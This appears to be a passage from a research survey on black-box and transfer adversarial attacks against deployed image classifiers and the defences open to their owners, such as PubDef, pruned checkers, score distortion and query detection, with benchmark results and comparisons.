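Many services return a confidence value for their top class but no scores for the others. For an untargeted attack, that value is nearly as useful as the full scores, because the correct class stays on top until the attack works and the attacker can watch its confidence fall. In a targeted attack, the class the attacker wants usually isn't on top, so its score is hidden.

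Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to this case as Ilyas and colleagues had adapted NES, by starting from a picture of the chosen class. NES shrinks the change only after its loss passes a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold made the adapted Square Attack worse, so Suya and colleagues halved the threshold whenever ten steps in a row failed to produce a useful smaller change.

Each attack could make up to 100,000 queries per image. As the number of queries rose, the adapted Square Attack clearly overtook NES and reached a success rate of just over 30%. But SignFlip, which uses only the label and not the confidence value, had a higher success rate than the adapted Square Attack over most of the query range.

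As of 2023, seeing the top label's confidence score gave a targeted attacker little practical advantage over seeing only the label. The score can't hurt the attacker, who can always ignore it, so this result reflects a lack of good methods for using it. A better method could change that, and there seems to be plenty of room for improvement. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while attacks with full scores succeeded nearly every time.

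### Computing time as the common limit

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps on the stand-in models, typically ten for untargeted attacks. The few papers that test targeted attacks don't agree on a number; Suya's group used 40, following one of them. An attacker has no reason to stop at these limits. Suya's group cites earlier work on real attackers, who prefer cheap, easily automated methods and care about total effort.

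One comparison tested 11 transfer attacks, all versions of the iterative fast gradient sign method, on 100 ImageNet images with a perturbation bound of 16/255. The stand-ins were DenseNet-121, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and the undefended targets were larger or older models from the same four families. Each attack ran for 100 steps in one test and for 30 minutes per batch of five images in another.

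Running the attacks for longer changed the results a great deal. On DenseNet-201, the targeted success rate of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with varied copies of the image, rose from below 20% to nearly 80% after enough steps. With the same number of steps, it looked slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, which averages gradients over neighbouring parts of the image. But MIDI-FGSM ran almost twice as fast, so it was better for a given amount of time.

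Success on the stand-ins reached 100% almost at once, but the attacks also kept improving on the target long after that, so an attacker who stops at 100% stops too early. The loss on the stand-ins isn't a reliable guide to when to stop either. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, untargeted success peaked after about ten steps, although the stand-ins' loss kept rising until the end.

MIDI-FGSM's success rate on DenseNet-201 then fluctuated between 70% and 80%. Some images must have fooled the target at one step and failed at a later one. An attacker who can submit several versions of an image and stop at the first success would succeed with these images, using the target's answers only to check whether each version worked.

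Running time also affects the choice between query-only attacks. One label-only method, BayesOpt, fits a statistical model to all the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query. In untargeted attacks on InceptionV3, BayesOpt had a higher success rate than RayS when both could make few queries, but RayS did much better when both had the same computing time. BayesOpt's model grows with every answer, becoming slow and using a lot of memory, so the method suits an attacker who can make few queries but has plenty of time.

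In the same experiments, Square Attack's opening pattern, which uses no feedback from the target, fooled the target on about 35% of images at the first query. That figure is a useful baseline for any untargeted attack said to need very few queries.

### Whether refinement helps: TransferBench

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) is a benchmark of attacks that use a set of stand-ins, called an ensemble. It tests whether adjusting the attack in response to the target's answers helps when the first image fails.

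The researchers split such an attack into two parts. The first uses a given set of weights to make an adversarial example on the stand-ins, without querying the target. The second submits the example to the target, reads the answer and chooses new weights. BASES, the method of Cai and colleagues, fits this description directly.

*TransferBench* addresses three weaknesses in earlier tests, which didn't account for how much the choice of stand-ins matters, left out robust targets, and didn't check whether the second part was necessary. It has 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although its project site lists 16. The site also lists 15 attacks and 11 target models, eight of them for ImageNet. Every attack gets a consistent query budget, and the benchmark records its success rate and average number of queries per success.

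The settings fall into three groups:

- In homogeneous settings, the stand-ins come from the same family of models as the target.
- In heterogeneous settings, they come from different families.
- In robust homogeneous settings, the target has been hardened against adversarial examples.

The attacks under test include GFCS, BASES and *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. According to the conference slides, most of the eight earlier methods used three or four stand-ins, but one used ten and BASES used 20. The results for BASES may be due to its larger set of stand-ins.

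The benchmark adds attacks that don't query the target at all and a baseline called the naive average, which gives every stand-in the same weight throughout. The naive average queries the target only to check whether an image has worked, so it can make repeated attempts, but the target's responses don't guide them.

Brau and colleagues found that success depended mostly on the choice of stand-ins. Sets from the target's own family transferred well, while those from other families did much worse. With mismatched stand-ins, the existing methods did worse than the baseline. Refinement never improved on the naive average, and the slides say that current methods lost to the baselines in every type of setting. The paper's abstract says, slightly more cautiously, that refinement brings little or no benefit. Robust targets remained hard to attack with any of the methods.

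If the stand-ins matter more than the refinement, an attacker might do better to use the queries to choose stand-ins, as Maho and colleagues proposed in 2023.

### Reconciling TransferBench with the low query counts

Papers on two earlier combined attacks reported very low query counts. BASES needed an average of 1.8 to 3.0 queries for targeted attacks on three ImageNet models. GFCS, from Lord and colleagues, needed a median of 4 to 18 for untargeted attacks with one stand-in. TransferBench also found that attacks transfer well when the stand-ins are similar to the target, which is consistent with these counts. It differs from the earlier papers on whether the target's answers are useful for anything except telling the attacker when to stop.

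The choice of stand-ins explains much of BASES's success. Its stand-ins included close relatives of all three targets, which makes those tests homogeneous in TransferBench's terms. Most of its untargeted attacks worked before any refinement. Tang (2024) reports in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* that success drops significantly when, for example, a set of convolutional networks is used to attack a vision transformer.

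The targets in these headline results were also undefended, and the baselines didn't give the attacker a comparable number of plain retries. On VGG-19, 54% of BASES's first images worked, and the search raised this to 96%. This improvement isn't enough to prove that the target's answers were useful, because four independent attempts with a 54% chance each would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.46⁴, which is also about 96%. Real attempts on one image aren't independent, since if one fails the next is likely to fail too, so the calculation doesn't show that the answers were useless.

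The label-only version of BASES supports TransferBench's conclusion. It succeeded almost every time on five of six targets, even though it used their answers only to determine when to stop. It generated its images with varied weights, so variety among the attempts may matter more than feedback.

The GFCS results are harder to reconcile with TransferBench. GFCS used a single ResNet stand-in, which worked well even against VGG-16 and InceptionV3, two models from other families. The hidden model's answers also made a clear difference. GFCS has a fallback search that uses those answers to find a step that helps, and without this search the attack failed on most InceptionV3 images.

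One likely cause is the query limit. Lord's group allowed 10,000 queries per image, and images that need this fallback search typically take many more queries than the median. Under a much smaller limit, GFCS would lose many of them. GFCS also accepts or rejects each change to the image based on the answers, whereas BASES uses them to adjust weights between complete attacks. Neither difference easily explains why GFCS would do worse than equal weights even when the stand-ins are closely related to the target. A test that gave both methods the same stand-ins and varied only the query limit would help settle this.

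### Adversarially trained targets

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) repeated 13 black-box attacks on defended models. They began with two ResNet-50 targets, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The attacks were untargeted, covered 5,000 ImageNet images and could change each pixel value by at most 4/255. An attack succeeded if it changed the target's answer.

The next table covers four attacks and includes AutoAttack, which has full access to the target's weights, for comparison. LGV is a pure transfer attack that trains one stand-in further to collect many slightly different versions of it. TREMBA trains a generator on four stand-ins and uses the target's answers to search over the generator's inputs. In this comparison, BASES used ten stand-ins and Square Attack used none. All the stand-ins had ordinary training. Swin-L is a large transformer that ranked first on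 RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 90.11% | 2.92% | 1.03% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 1.26% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 1.25% |
| Square Attack | 79.04% | 16.05% | 8.65% |
| AutoAttack | Not reported | 43.84% | 25.98% |

The paper also gives 79% as Square Attack's success rate at a larger bound of 16/255, so its figure for the ordinary model is uncertain.

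AutoAttack fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on almost 44% of images, so the model still has many weaknesses. Attacks with ordinary stand-ins rarely found them, even when they combined ten stand-ins with the target's answers. Square Attack, a random search with no stand-in to mislead it, did several times better.

Djilani's group gave BASES and TREMBA four times the query budget, but both still did far worse on the adversarially trained model than on the ordinary one. In another test, which appears to use the 16/255 bound, doubling the budget raised BASES's success rate on the adversarially trained model only from 13.76% to 14.05%. TREMBA's rose from 32.67% to 37.79%, which is more than the "negligible" effect the paper describes. The BASES result is consistent with TransferBench's finding about refinement.

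Running the transfer attacks for five times as many steps on the stand-ins raised their success on the adversarially trained model by at most about three percentage points. Suya and colleagues saw large gains from running attacks longer, but those were targeted attacks on undefended models.

Djilani and colleagues then tested whether robust stand-ins would make the attacks more successful. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, success rates fell by 35 percentage points on average, and the rate for BASES fell from 81.08% to 17.94%. Against defended models, success rates rose by between 6 and 7 points on average. The rate for BASES against Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

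That last gain may partly reflect similarity between the stand-ins and the target, because BASES's robust stand-ins included a smaller Swin model that Swin-L's developers had trained by the same recipe. But GHOST, a transfer attack that varies a network's internal shortcut connections, also rose from 0.53% to 8.16% against Swin-L, with a robust convolutional network as its only stand-in. The group compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of robust targets were more similar to those of robust stand-ins than to those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. They also cite *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of 59 attacks, as finding that transfer improves when the stand-in and the target had the same kind of training.

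The result for ordinary targets seems to contradict Awad and colleagues, who found that adversarially trained stand-ins were slightly better even against ordinary models. But Awad's stand-ins had trained against changes of only 2/255, while Djilani's group chose some of the most robust models available. Awad's attack could also change each pixel four times as much. Mild adversarial training may improve transfer by smoothing the stand-in, while strong training makes it rely on different features from an ordinary target. Djilani and colleagues did not study mildly robust models, so neither paper tests this explanation directly.

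One defended model shows how much the attacker's choice of stand-ins affects a ranking. It combines a robust model with an ordinary one and came second on RobustBench. Yet against seven of the black-box attacks, including BASES, it did worse than models with plain adversarial training. The researchers suspect that attacks built on ordinary stand-ins transfer to its ordinary component.

### Commercial services

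All the comparisons so far used models that the researchers ran themselves. In a workshop paper, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) argue that such tests exaggerate the threat to image classifiers offered as cloud services. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Wu and colleagues attacked cloud services directly and concluded that black-box attacks are less effective there than those papers suggest. They blame several common mistakes in the earlier evaluations, presumably including testing on local models, since they chose to attack the services themselves.

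A local test can mislead because a service may resize or crop an image before classifying it, which alters the attacker's changes. Djilani and colleagues cite work in which preprocessing that the attacker didn't know about made attacks seven times less effective. Attacks designed in the same work to account for the preprocessing easily overcame it, so it is an obstacle mainly for an attacker who uses a laboratory method unchanged.

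In other direct tests on commercial labelling services, BASES and DPAttack both succeeded on most images with few queries. These results conflict with the previous ones, perhaps partly because both tests could count a new top label as a success even when that label was also correct.

Even a reliable ranking of attacks on image services might not hold for other targets. Suya and colleagues point out that image classification isn't itself security-critical, and that there is little evidence people attacking malware filters would choose their methods based on image results.

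## Defences for the owner of the deployed model

An owner can try to weaken the link between the target and its base model, make the target more resistant to adversarial examples built on independently trained stand-ins, or make its outputs less useful to an attacker's search. Most of these defences somewhat reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Those that don't reduce it leave all of the target's labels unchanged, including the incorrect ones.

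### Moving the features away from the base

Wang and colleagues first tried a defence that deletes random pixels before classification, repeats this three times and takes a majority vote. With about 40% of the pixels deleted, the face model's accuracy fell from 98.55% to 91.4%, and the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 92.6% to 30.3%. Untargeted attacks still worked 92.47% of the time. An attacker who expects the deletions can include them when optimising the image.

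Their better defence retrains the model so that its internal outputs no longer match the base's. The owner unfreezes every layer and trains on the private data again, under an extra constraint. Let g_K(x) and f_K(x) be the outputs of layer K, the last layer that had been frozen, in the base and in the target. The owner solves

minimise Σₓ L(f, x, y) subject to Σₓ ‖w ∘ (f_K(x) − g_K(x))‖₂ > D_min

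where ∘ multiplies element by element, and w gives more weight to units that strongly affect the next layer. The owner can keep raising D_min for as long as ordinary accuracy stays acceptable.

On faces, this defence cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 30.87%, about the same as pixel deletion, but accuracy fell only to 95.69%. On irises, targeted success fell to 12.6% and accuracy rose from 88.27% to 91.0%. Untargeted attacks still succeeded 91.45% of the time on faces and 94.83% on irises. Retraining the face model took two hours instead of a few minutes.

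The constraint alone doesn't guarantee protection. If training added the same vector c to layer K's output for every image, and the later layers learned to subtract it, the distance from the base would be large. But f_K(x′) − f_K(xₜ) would still equal g_K(x′) − g_K(xₜ), so an image x′ that matched xₜ on the base would also match it on the target. Targeted attacks succeeded less often, which suggests that training changed layer K in a more useful way than this, at least on these datasets.

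The retrained models also defeat the test that identifies a base from evenly spread confidence values. With the true base as the candidate, the Gini coefficient averaged more than 0.9846, about the maximum possible for 65 faces. The extra constraint may not be the reason, because the test had already failed on models whose owners had retrained several layers in the ordinary way. The later test by Chen and colleagues, which needs only labels and works despite some retraining, might still identify the base.

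### Checking the answer with pruned two-class models

Wu and colleagues leave the target unchanged and check its answers with other models. For every pair of classes, the owner builds a checker that distinguishes only those two. The owner starts from the base model, removes the filters and connections that respond least to images of the two classes, and trains the unfrozen layers on those images. The deletions differ for each pair, so the checkers' features differ from the base model's and from one another's.

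The target assigns each incoming image a class, say person t. The system then picks five checkers at random from those that compare t with somebody else, and rejects the image if any of the five outputs the other person.

The comparison below used 83 faces and 43 types of traffic sign.

| Defence | Faces: accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Signs: accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
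|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% | 96.5% | 43.5% | 95.2% |
| Neuron distances | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% | 94.0% | 8.4% | 62.7% |
| Five checkers | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 92.9% | 5.6% | 8.1% |

The checkers stopped more than 90% of the adversarial images, including the untargeted ones that retraining had mostly let through. They lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on faces and 3.6 on signs. They also increased the time to classify an image on one processor core from 0.54 seconds to 2.11.

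Five checkers are enough, probably because most of them can only guess when given an adversarial image. If they erred independently, a success rate of 8.5% would mean that each one passed about 61% of the adversarial images (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.085), which isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. An image of person s altered to pass for t usually goes to checkers that compare t with some third person, and those checkers were not trained on images of s. The pruning therefore only has to stop the attacker's change from carrying over to the checkers, since five checkers that are each close to guessing will rarely all pass the same image.

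Rejection works for a login, where the user can try again, but less well for a car, because an attacker who gets a stop sign rejected has still prevented the car from reading it. Wu's group also describe a version in which every checker votes on the correct class. It recovered the correct class for about 91% of adversarial faces and 96% of adversarial signs, but 83 classes need 83 · 82 / 2 = 3,403 checkers, and all of them must run on each image.

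Even the five-checker version has to keep all 3,403 checkers available. The paper reports only 3% extra memory, including 14.25 MB to record the pruned connections. That is one bit for each of 120 million weights, which is enough for only one checker. If each checker needs its own record, the records would take nearly 50 GB.

The results also depend on the attacker not knowing about the checkers. When the attacker knew the method but not how heavily the owner had pruned each layer, untargeted success on faces rose from 8.5% to 40.0%. When the attacker could rebuild the pruned models exactly, untargeted success reached 80.1% and targeted success reached 26.2%. Wu's group still conclude that the system stays robust when the attacker knows the defence, which is hard to reconcile with the 80.1% figure. The test seems to have used a single checker, so a random group of five might do better. Rebuilding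 the models exactly would also require the owner's private data.

### Adversarial fine-tuning of a public encoder

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, asked whether an owner can make the features copied from a public encoder harder to disturb. Their attacker uses the public encoder to make one fixed pattern that, when added to any image, should cause some wrong answer in any model built on that encoder.

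Standard defences worked poorly. When only the new last layer was adversarially trained, the attacks still had an average success rate above 50%, because the frozen encoder was an exact copy of the attacker's. The success rate also stayed high after 80% of the encoder's weights were pruned, which suggests that Wu's results come more from the two-class checkers and their vetoes than from pruning. Adversarial training of the whole model overwrote much of what the encoder had learned. On STL-10, with one encoder trained on ImageNet, the best standard method reached 50.79% ordinary accuracy, against 62.81% for an undefended model.

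The group's own method, Gen-AF, has two stages. The owner first trains the whole model on adversarial examples, with a learning rate 50 times smaller for the encoder than for the new classifier. An extra loss term keeps the pattern of similarities between images the same with and without the attack. In the second stage, the owner perturbs the weights of one layer at a time and measures how much the loss on adversarial examples rises. The owner then trains only the 20% of layers that matter least for robustness, using clean images.

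On the same STL-10 task, Gen-AF reached 68.69% ordinary accuracy and between 62.28% and 68.65% under five attacks. Across ten encoder training methods, two pre-training datasets and six private tasks, ordinary accuracy fell in 34 of 120 cases, by up to 22.6 points, and rose in the other 86. Such frequent gains suggest that the undefended models could have been trained better, so the defence probably reduces accuracy more than these comparisons show.

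Accuracy under attack, averaged over the six tasks, ranged from about 59% to 90% depending on the encoder and the attack. Some individual results were much worse, with one model's accuracy falling from 84.40% to 14.20% under one of the attacks.

The five attacks used to test Gen-AF each added the same pattern to every image, but Lei and colleagues found that a pattern computed for each image works far more often. Gen-AF's results therefore don't show how well it would resist an attacker who optimises every image separately, as Wang's group did.

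### Training against public models

Independently trained stand-ins pose a different problem, because the target has no inherited features to move. Sitawarin and colleagues built PubDef to defend against attackers limited to public models. They treat the problem as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an attack algorithm, and the owner picks a target model. The owner's payoff is the target's accuracy on the images the attack produces.

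In the simplest version, the owner trains one model against each possible attack and chooses among them at random. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two attacks, and each of the owner's two models is 95% accurate against the attack it trained on and 50% against the other. If the owner always used the same model, the attacker would use the other attack, and accuracy would be 50%. If the owner chose between the models with equal probability, accuracy would average 72.5% whichever attack was used. The real version, with four public models and one algorithm, gave 73.0%.

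Training a single model against all four attacks worked much better. Its accuracy ranged from 90.4% to 96.3%, depending on the attack. The training minimises

L(f, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(f, x′ᵢ, y)

where x′ᵢ is the example that attack i produces from image x, and πᵢ is the weight on that attack. No efficient method is known for finding the best strategies in this larger game, so the group tried several rules for setting the weights.

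Ordinary adversarial training requires new adversarial examples at every step. PubDef's examples come from public models whose weights never change, so the owner can make them once in advance. For 50 passes through the data, PubDef's developers estimated that it takes about half as much total computation as adversarial training. The model also has to resist only a limited set of changes rather than every change within the perturbation bound, which probably explains why it loses so little accuracy on unmodified inputs.

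The owner doesn't need to train against every public model. How the public models had been trained mattered most, so the group used one from each of four types: ordinary, adversarially trained under an ℓ∞ bound, adversarially trained under an ℓ₂ bound, and trained to withstand corruptions such as blur. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they used three, because they found no public models of the ℓ₂ type. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the ℓ₂ model cut accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption model cut it by 31.7. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered accuracy on unattacked images by about the same amount.

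The table gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy under the most successful of the 264 combinations of public model and algorithm.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3%, 0.0% | 81.5%, 0.0% | 80.4%, 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3%, 68.8% | 68.8%, 32.8% | 63.0%, 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1%, 88.6% | 76.2%, 50.8% | 78.6%, 63.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 62% for ImageNet under attack instead of 63.0%. Both figures are correct, but they come from different training runs. The first run weighted every attack equally and reached 62.3%, which the abstract rounds down. The second gave more weight to the attacks causing the highest loss and reached 63.0%. Other weighting rules gave between 57.3% and 62.8%. The group picked the rule after seeing these results, so an owner who had to choose in advance might do a few points worse. Even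 the lowest figure is far above the 36.2% of the best adversarially trained model.

PubDef was trained against only three or four of the 264 combinations of public model and attack algorithm. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 70.6% against the attacks used in training and 63.0% against the strongest of the others. Sitawarin's group suspect that it worked against unseen attacks because transferred examples occupy a small part of the space of possible changes. Changes made on different adversarially trained models pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.23 or 0.24 between models of the same type. The average was only 0.04 for ordinary models, so the explanation doesn't apply to them.

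The scores assume that the attacker uses the same combination for every image. An attacker who can submit several versions of an image can try several combinations until one works, which would lower PubDef's accuracy further. Attacking several public models at once did not help the attacker. On CIFAR-10, PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy against the best such attack, compared with 88.6% against the best attack from one model.

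### PubDef outside its assumptions

If the weights of a model defended with PubDef leak, an attacker can use them to reduce its accuracy to zero. PubDef also does badly against attacks that repeatedly query the service to search for an adversarial input, if the service returns scores. The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under Square Attack, one such attack, with and without a second defence that adds random noise to each input.

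| Model | No attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Adversarially trained, with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef, with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

With noise, PubDef matches the adversarially trained model's robustness but loses most of its advantage in ordinary accuracy. The 79.8% may also be too high for larger query budgets, since attackers can average out the noise by repeating queries.

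Returning only labels doesn't solve the problem either. After 1,000 label-only queries on CIFAR-10, one attack fooled PubDef with an average change of 0.047 per pixel, compared with 0.154 for the adversarially trained model. On ImageNet, the same attack needed a slightly smaller change to fool PubDef than to fool a model with no defence.

PubDef assumes that attackers don't train a private stand-in. Sitawarin's group accept that an attacker who did so, for example by paying people to label images or by using the target's own answers, might get round the defence. Such an attacker could also follow the published PubDef recipe, since the public models are available to everyone. The resulting stand-in should have a similar kind of robustness to the target's, and Djilani and colleagues found that robust stand-ins worked better than non-robust ones against robust targets.

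If nobody has published a classifier of the same 65 people, the owner of the face classifier has no public model to train PubDef against. The attacker's obvious stand-in is then the base model, VGG-Face, so the owner needs one of the defences that weaken the link between the base and the deployed model.

### Hiding or distorting the scores

Returning only the top label does not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, though some users need the confidence values. It no longer gives much protection against untargeted attacks, which can now succeed with a few dozen labels.

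If a service has to return scores, the owner can make them misleading. Score-based attacks usually follow the margin, the amount by which the top class beats the runner-up. An earlier defence called AAA reported a false margin that rose as the true one fell within short intervals. With intervals of length 8, a true margin of 7 appeared as 1 and a true margin of 2 appeared as 6. An attacker who noticed could look for higher values instead of lower ones. A later version mixed rising and falling stretches to prevent this, but *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) showed that an attacker could get around it by switching direction whenever the search stalled. This reduced the defended model's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

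Their replacement cuts each interval into narrow bands and alternates between two rules. Let τ be the interval's length, b its lower end, u = m − b, and h a number between 0 and 1. The reported margin is

b + hτ + (1 − h)u in half of the bands, and b + hτ − hu in the others.

A lower true margin gives a lower reported margin under the first rule and a higher one under the second, and the attacker can't tell which rule produced a given number. For example, with τ = 8, h = 0.3 and ten bands, four successive images with true margins of 6, 5, 3.8 and 2.8 have reported margins of 6.6, 0.9, 1.26 and 4.36. An attacker who accepts only lower values stops at the second image, although the later ones are better for the attack. An attacker who reverses direction there might equally go back to the first image.

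Fu and colleagues report that this defence kept accuracy on ImageNet higher than earlier defences did, even under the attack designed to defeat it. The defence uses only the model's scores, so it works with any classifier. It never changes the predicted label, so accuracy on ordinary inputs stays the same, but it has no effect on attacks that use only labels.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, choose the false scores by calculus. Let p be the true confidence values, p̃ the ones the service returns, and m and m̃ the margins they give. For each query, the service looks for p̃ that solves

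minimise ∇ₓm̃ · ∇ₓm subject to ‖p̃ − p‖₁ ≤ ξ

while keeping the same top class. A negative dot product means that a small step which appears to reduce the margin really increases it. The method involves no randomness, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query and averaging. It does require the model's gradients for every query, which takes more computing than an ordinary prediction.

Javeri and colleagues tested the defence against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and report that it lowered attack success without reducing ordinary accuracy. Their theorem does not prove their further claim that the method slows attacks that estimate gradients. It gives an upper limit on how far such an attack can still be from settling after a given number of queries, and the defence raises this limit. A higher limit takes away the attacker's guarantee of progress, but the attack could still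 progress quickly.

Both defences have to keep the scores useful to honest customers, which limits how much they can hide. If the reported margin is never wrong by more than e (τ for the first defence, ξ for the second), any change that lowers the true margin by more than 2e must also lower the reported one. The defences can therefore mask only smaller changes. A combined attack such as GFCS, which tests whole steps along a stand-in's gradient, may lose less effectiveness than an attack that estimates gradients from small differences.

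### Detecting a series of similar queries

The owner can also look for signs of a search in the queries. An attacker estimating a gradient submits dozens of images that differ only by faint noise, which few honest users would do. A detector stores a compact description of each query, compares new queries with old ones, and blocks or flags an account when too many are nearly identical. This doesn't require changing the classifier, but the owner has to store the query history, and the detector can raise false alarms, for example when someone uploads a burst of photographs or successive frames of a video.

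Adaptive attackers have defeated published detectors of this kind.

Fu and colleagues regard detection as a separate defence from altering scores, because it limits the number of queries and so pushes attackers towards methods that need few. This favours attackers with good stand-ins, who may need only two or three queries per image and so give a detector very little to compare. Attackers can also avoid detection by spreading these queries across several accounts, unless the owner compares queries from all customers.

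### Why one submitted image gets past query defences

A transfer attack uses none of the target's answers, so its success depends only on where the target's class boundaries lie. Hiding the scores doesn't move those boundaries. Altering the scores leaves the label unchanged by design, so if the target misclassifies the image, the service still returns the wrong label, with a distorted confidence. A detector that compares each query with earlier ones has nothing to compare the first query with.

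Query defences can't stop a layer-matching attack on a fine-tuned model whose base the attacker already knows. They can make the base harder to find, but they can't affect the final image. To stop that image, the owner has to change how the system classifies it, by retraining the model, altering the input or adding checkers. These defences usually reduce accuracy.

### Whether to disclose a defence

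An owner who announces a defence may help attackers choose a stand-in. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* treats this as a game in which the owner deploys a model with or without a defence, and the attacker picks a stand-in with or without one. Attacks succeeded more often when both models had a defence or neither did. The target can therefore sometimes be less secure if the attacker knows whether it has a defence, even without knowing how that defence works.

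In tests by Djilani and colleagues, BASES with ordinary stand-ins fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.08% of images and the defended Swin-L on 1.26%. With robust stand-ins, the rates were 17.94% and 12.55%. An attacker who knows these rates but not which kind of model a service runs would do better with ordinary stand-ins unless more than about 85% of services use defended models. Below that share, an owner who deploys Swin-L without announcing it faces a success rate of 1.26%. Announcing it would raise the rate to 12.55%, because the attacker would switch to robust stand-ins.

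Secrecy about whether a model is defended helps here only because attackers can't assume that it is. Adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs enough that many owners go without it. If owners cared only about safety from these attacks, they would all defend their models, because in these figures the defended model is safer whichever stand-ins the attacker picks. Attackers would then expect a defence, choose robust stand-ins and learn nothing from an announcement.

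Revealing how a defence works can weaken it more than revealing that it exists. Wu's checkers became much weaker once the attacker knew how they worked, and weaker still once the attacker could copy them. PubDef's published accuracy already allows for an attacker who knows the owner's strategy and picks the best public model in response, so announcing the strategy should do little to weaken the defence against that attacker. The announcement would be more useful to an attacker willing to train a new stand-in from the published recipe.
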